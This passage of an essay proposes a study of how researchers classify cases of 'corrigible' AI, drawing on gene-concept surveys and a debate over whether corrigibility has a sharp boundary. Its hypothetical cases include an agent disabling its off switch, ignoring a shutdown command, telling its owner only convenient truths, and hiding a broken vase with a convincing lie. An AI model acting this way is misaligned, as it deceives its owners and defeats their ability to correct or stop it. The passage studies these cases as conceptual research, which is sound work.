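Sorting studies and theorems test different parts of clarity. A sorting study of "same size" that used only finite collections would have missed the contradiction that appears with infinite ones. A theorem about one definition of corrigibility can't show that anyone else uses that definition.

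### How would one run a study of "corrigible"?

Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind for corrigibility. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* says that people in alignment use the word in many ways, but it doesn't say how often they would disagree about a particular case.

The organizers could write roughly 60 short cases before choosing a definition to test. They should expect the answer to be yes for about half of them. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, violations were so rare on some measures that a few disagreements pushed kappa close to zero or below.

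Some cases should be easy, such as an agent that disables its off switch. Others should be cases that the formal definitions treat differently, such as an agent that repairs a broken switch, one that wants to be shut down, or one that obeys every order but tells its owner only convenient truths.

Some cases should also come in pairs that differ only in outcome. In one well-known experiment, most people said that someone who caused a harmful side effect did so intentionally, but that someone who caused a helpful one did not. People might likewise call an AI that ignores a shutdown command corrigible if it then saves a patient, and incorrigible if the patient dies. Shepherd and Justus recommend such experiments as preparation for a formal definition, because the results can reveal bias, vague areas and words that cover several concepts. "Innate", for example, can mean fixed, typical of a species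 or having a purpose.

The study should also test the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction, made in reply to Yudkowsky's challenge, that corrigibility may have a sharp boundary. Suppose an AI breaks a vase while cleaning your house. It could tell you, clean up silently, hide the evidence badly, or replace the vase and lie so well that you never find out. Judging by what you see, you might rate these 9, 6, 2 and 10 respectively. The high-scoring behaviours fall into two groups, one honest and one deceptive, with low-scoring behaviours between them. People who drew the line at different places in that gap would still classify the high-scoring behaviours the same way.

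Another participant in the discussion doubted that the groups would stay separate once behaviour could vary in many ways at once. Christiano admitted that he couldn't define a space of behaviours in which they were separate. This matters in practice because *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* links a sharp distinction to the hope that an agent trained to be corrigible will stay corrigible in new situations. If Christiano is right, people should agree strongly about cases at either end, even when they differ in several ways.

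The participants should include researchers who work on shutdown, uncertainty about human preferences, and human oversight, and some people from outside the field. They should answer without talking to each other. Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004), in *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, surveyed biologists because philosophers and historians had argued that researchers in different fields think of genes differently. In an earlier draft questionnaire, *Representing the role of genes in development* (Stotz 1999), respondents mark every answer they agree with and then choose the best. The same format would show whether researchers who accept several descriptions of corrigibility disagree about which one is central.

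Asking people about some of the cases again later would show how consistent each person is, and asking them to predict the others' answers would show whether they know when they disagree. If researchers on shutdown agree with each other but not with researchers on oversight, the word probably covers at least two concepts. If people often change their answers, the idea is probably vague. The organizers could then check which formal definition best matches how people sort the cases.

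Such a study would measure what people mean by "corrigible" now, after years of papers about it. To learn what people meant earlier, annotators could read old forum posts and judge how each writer would have sorted the same cases. The annotators would need a "can't tell" option, because many writers probably never considered whether a corrigible agent should repair its own switch.
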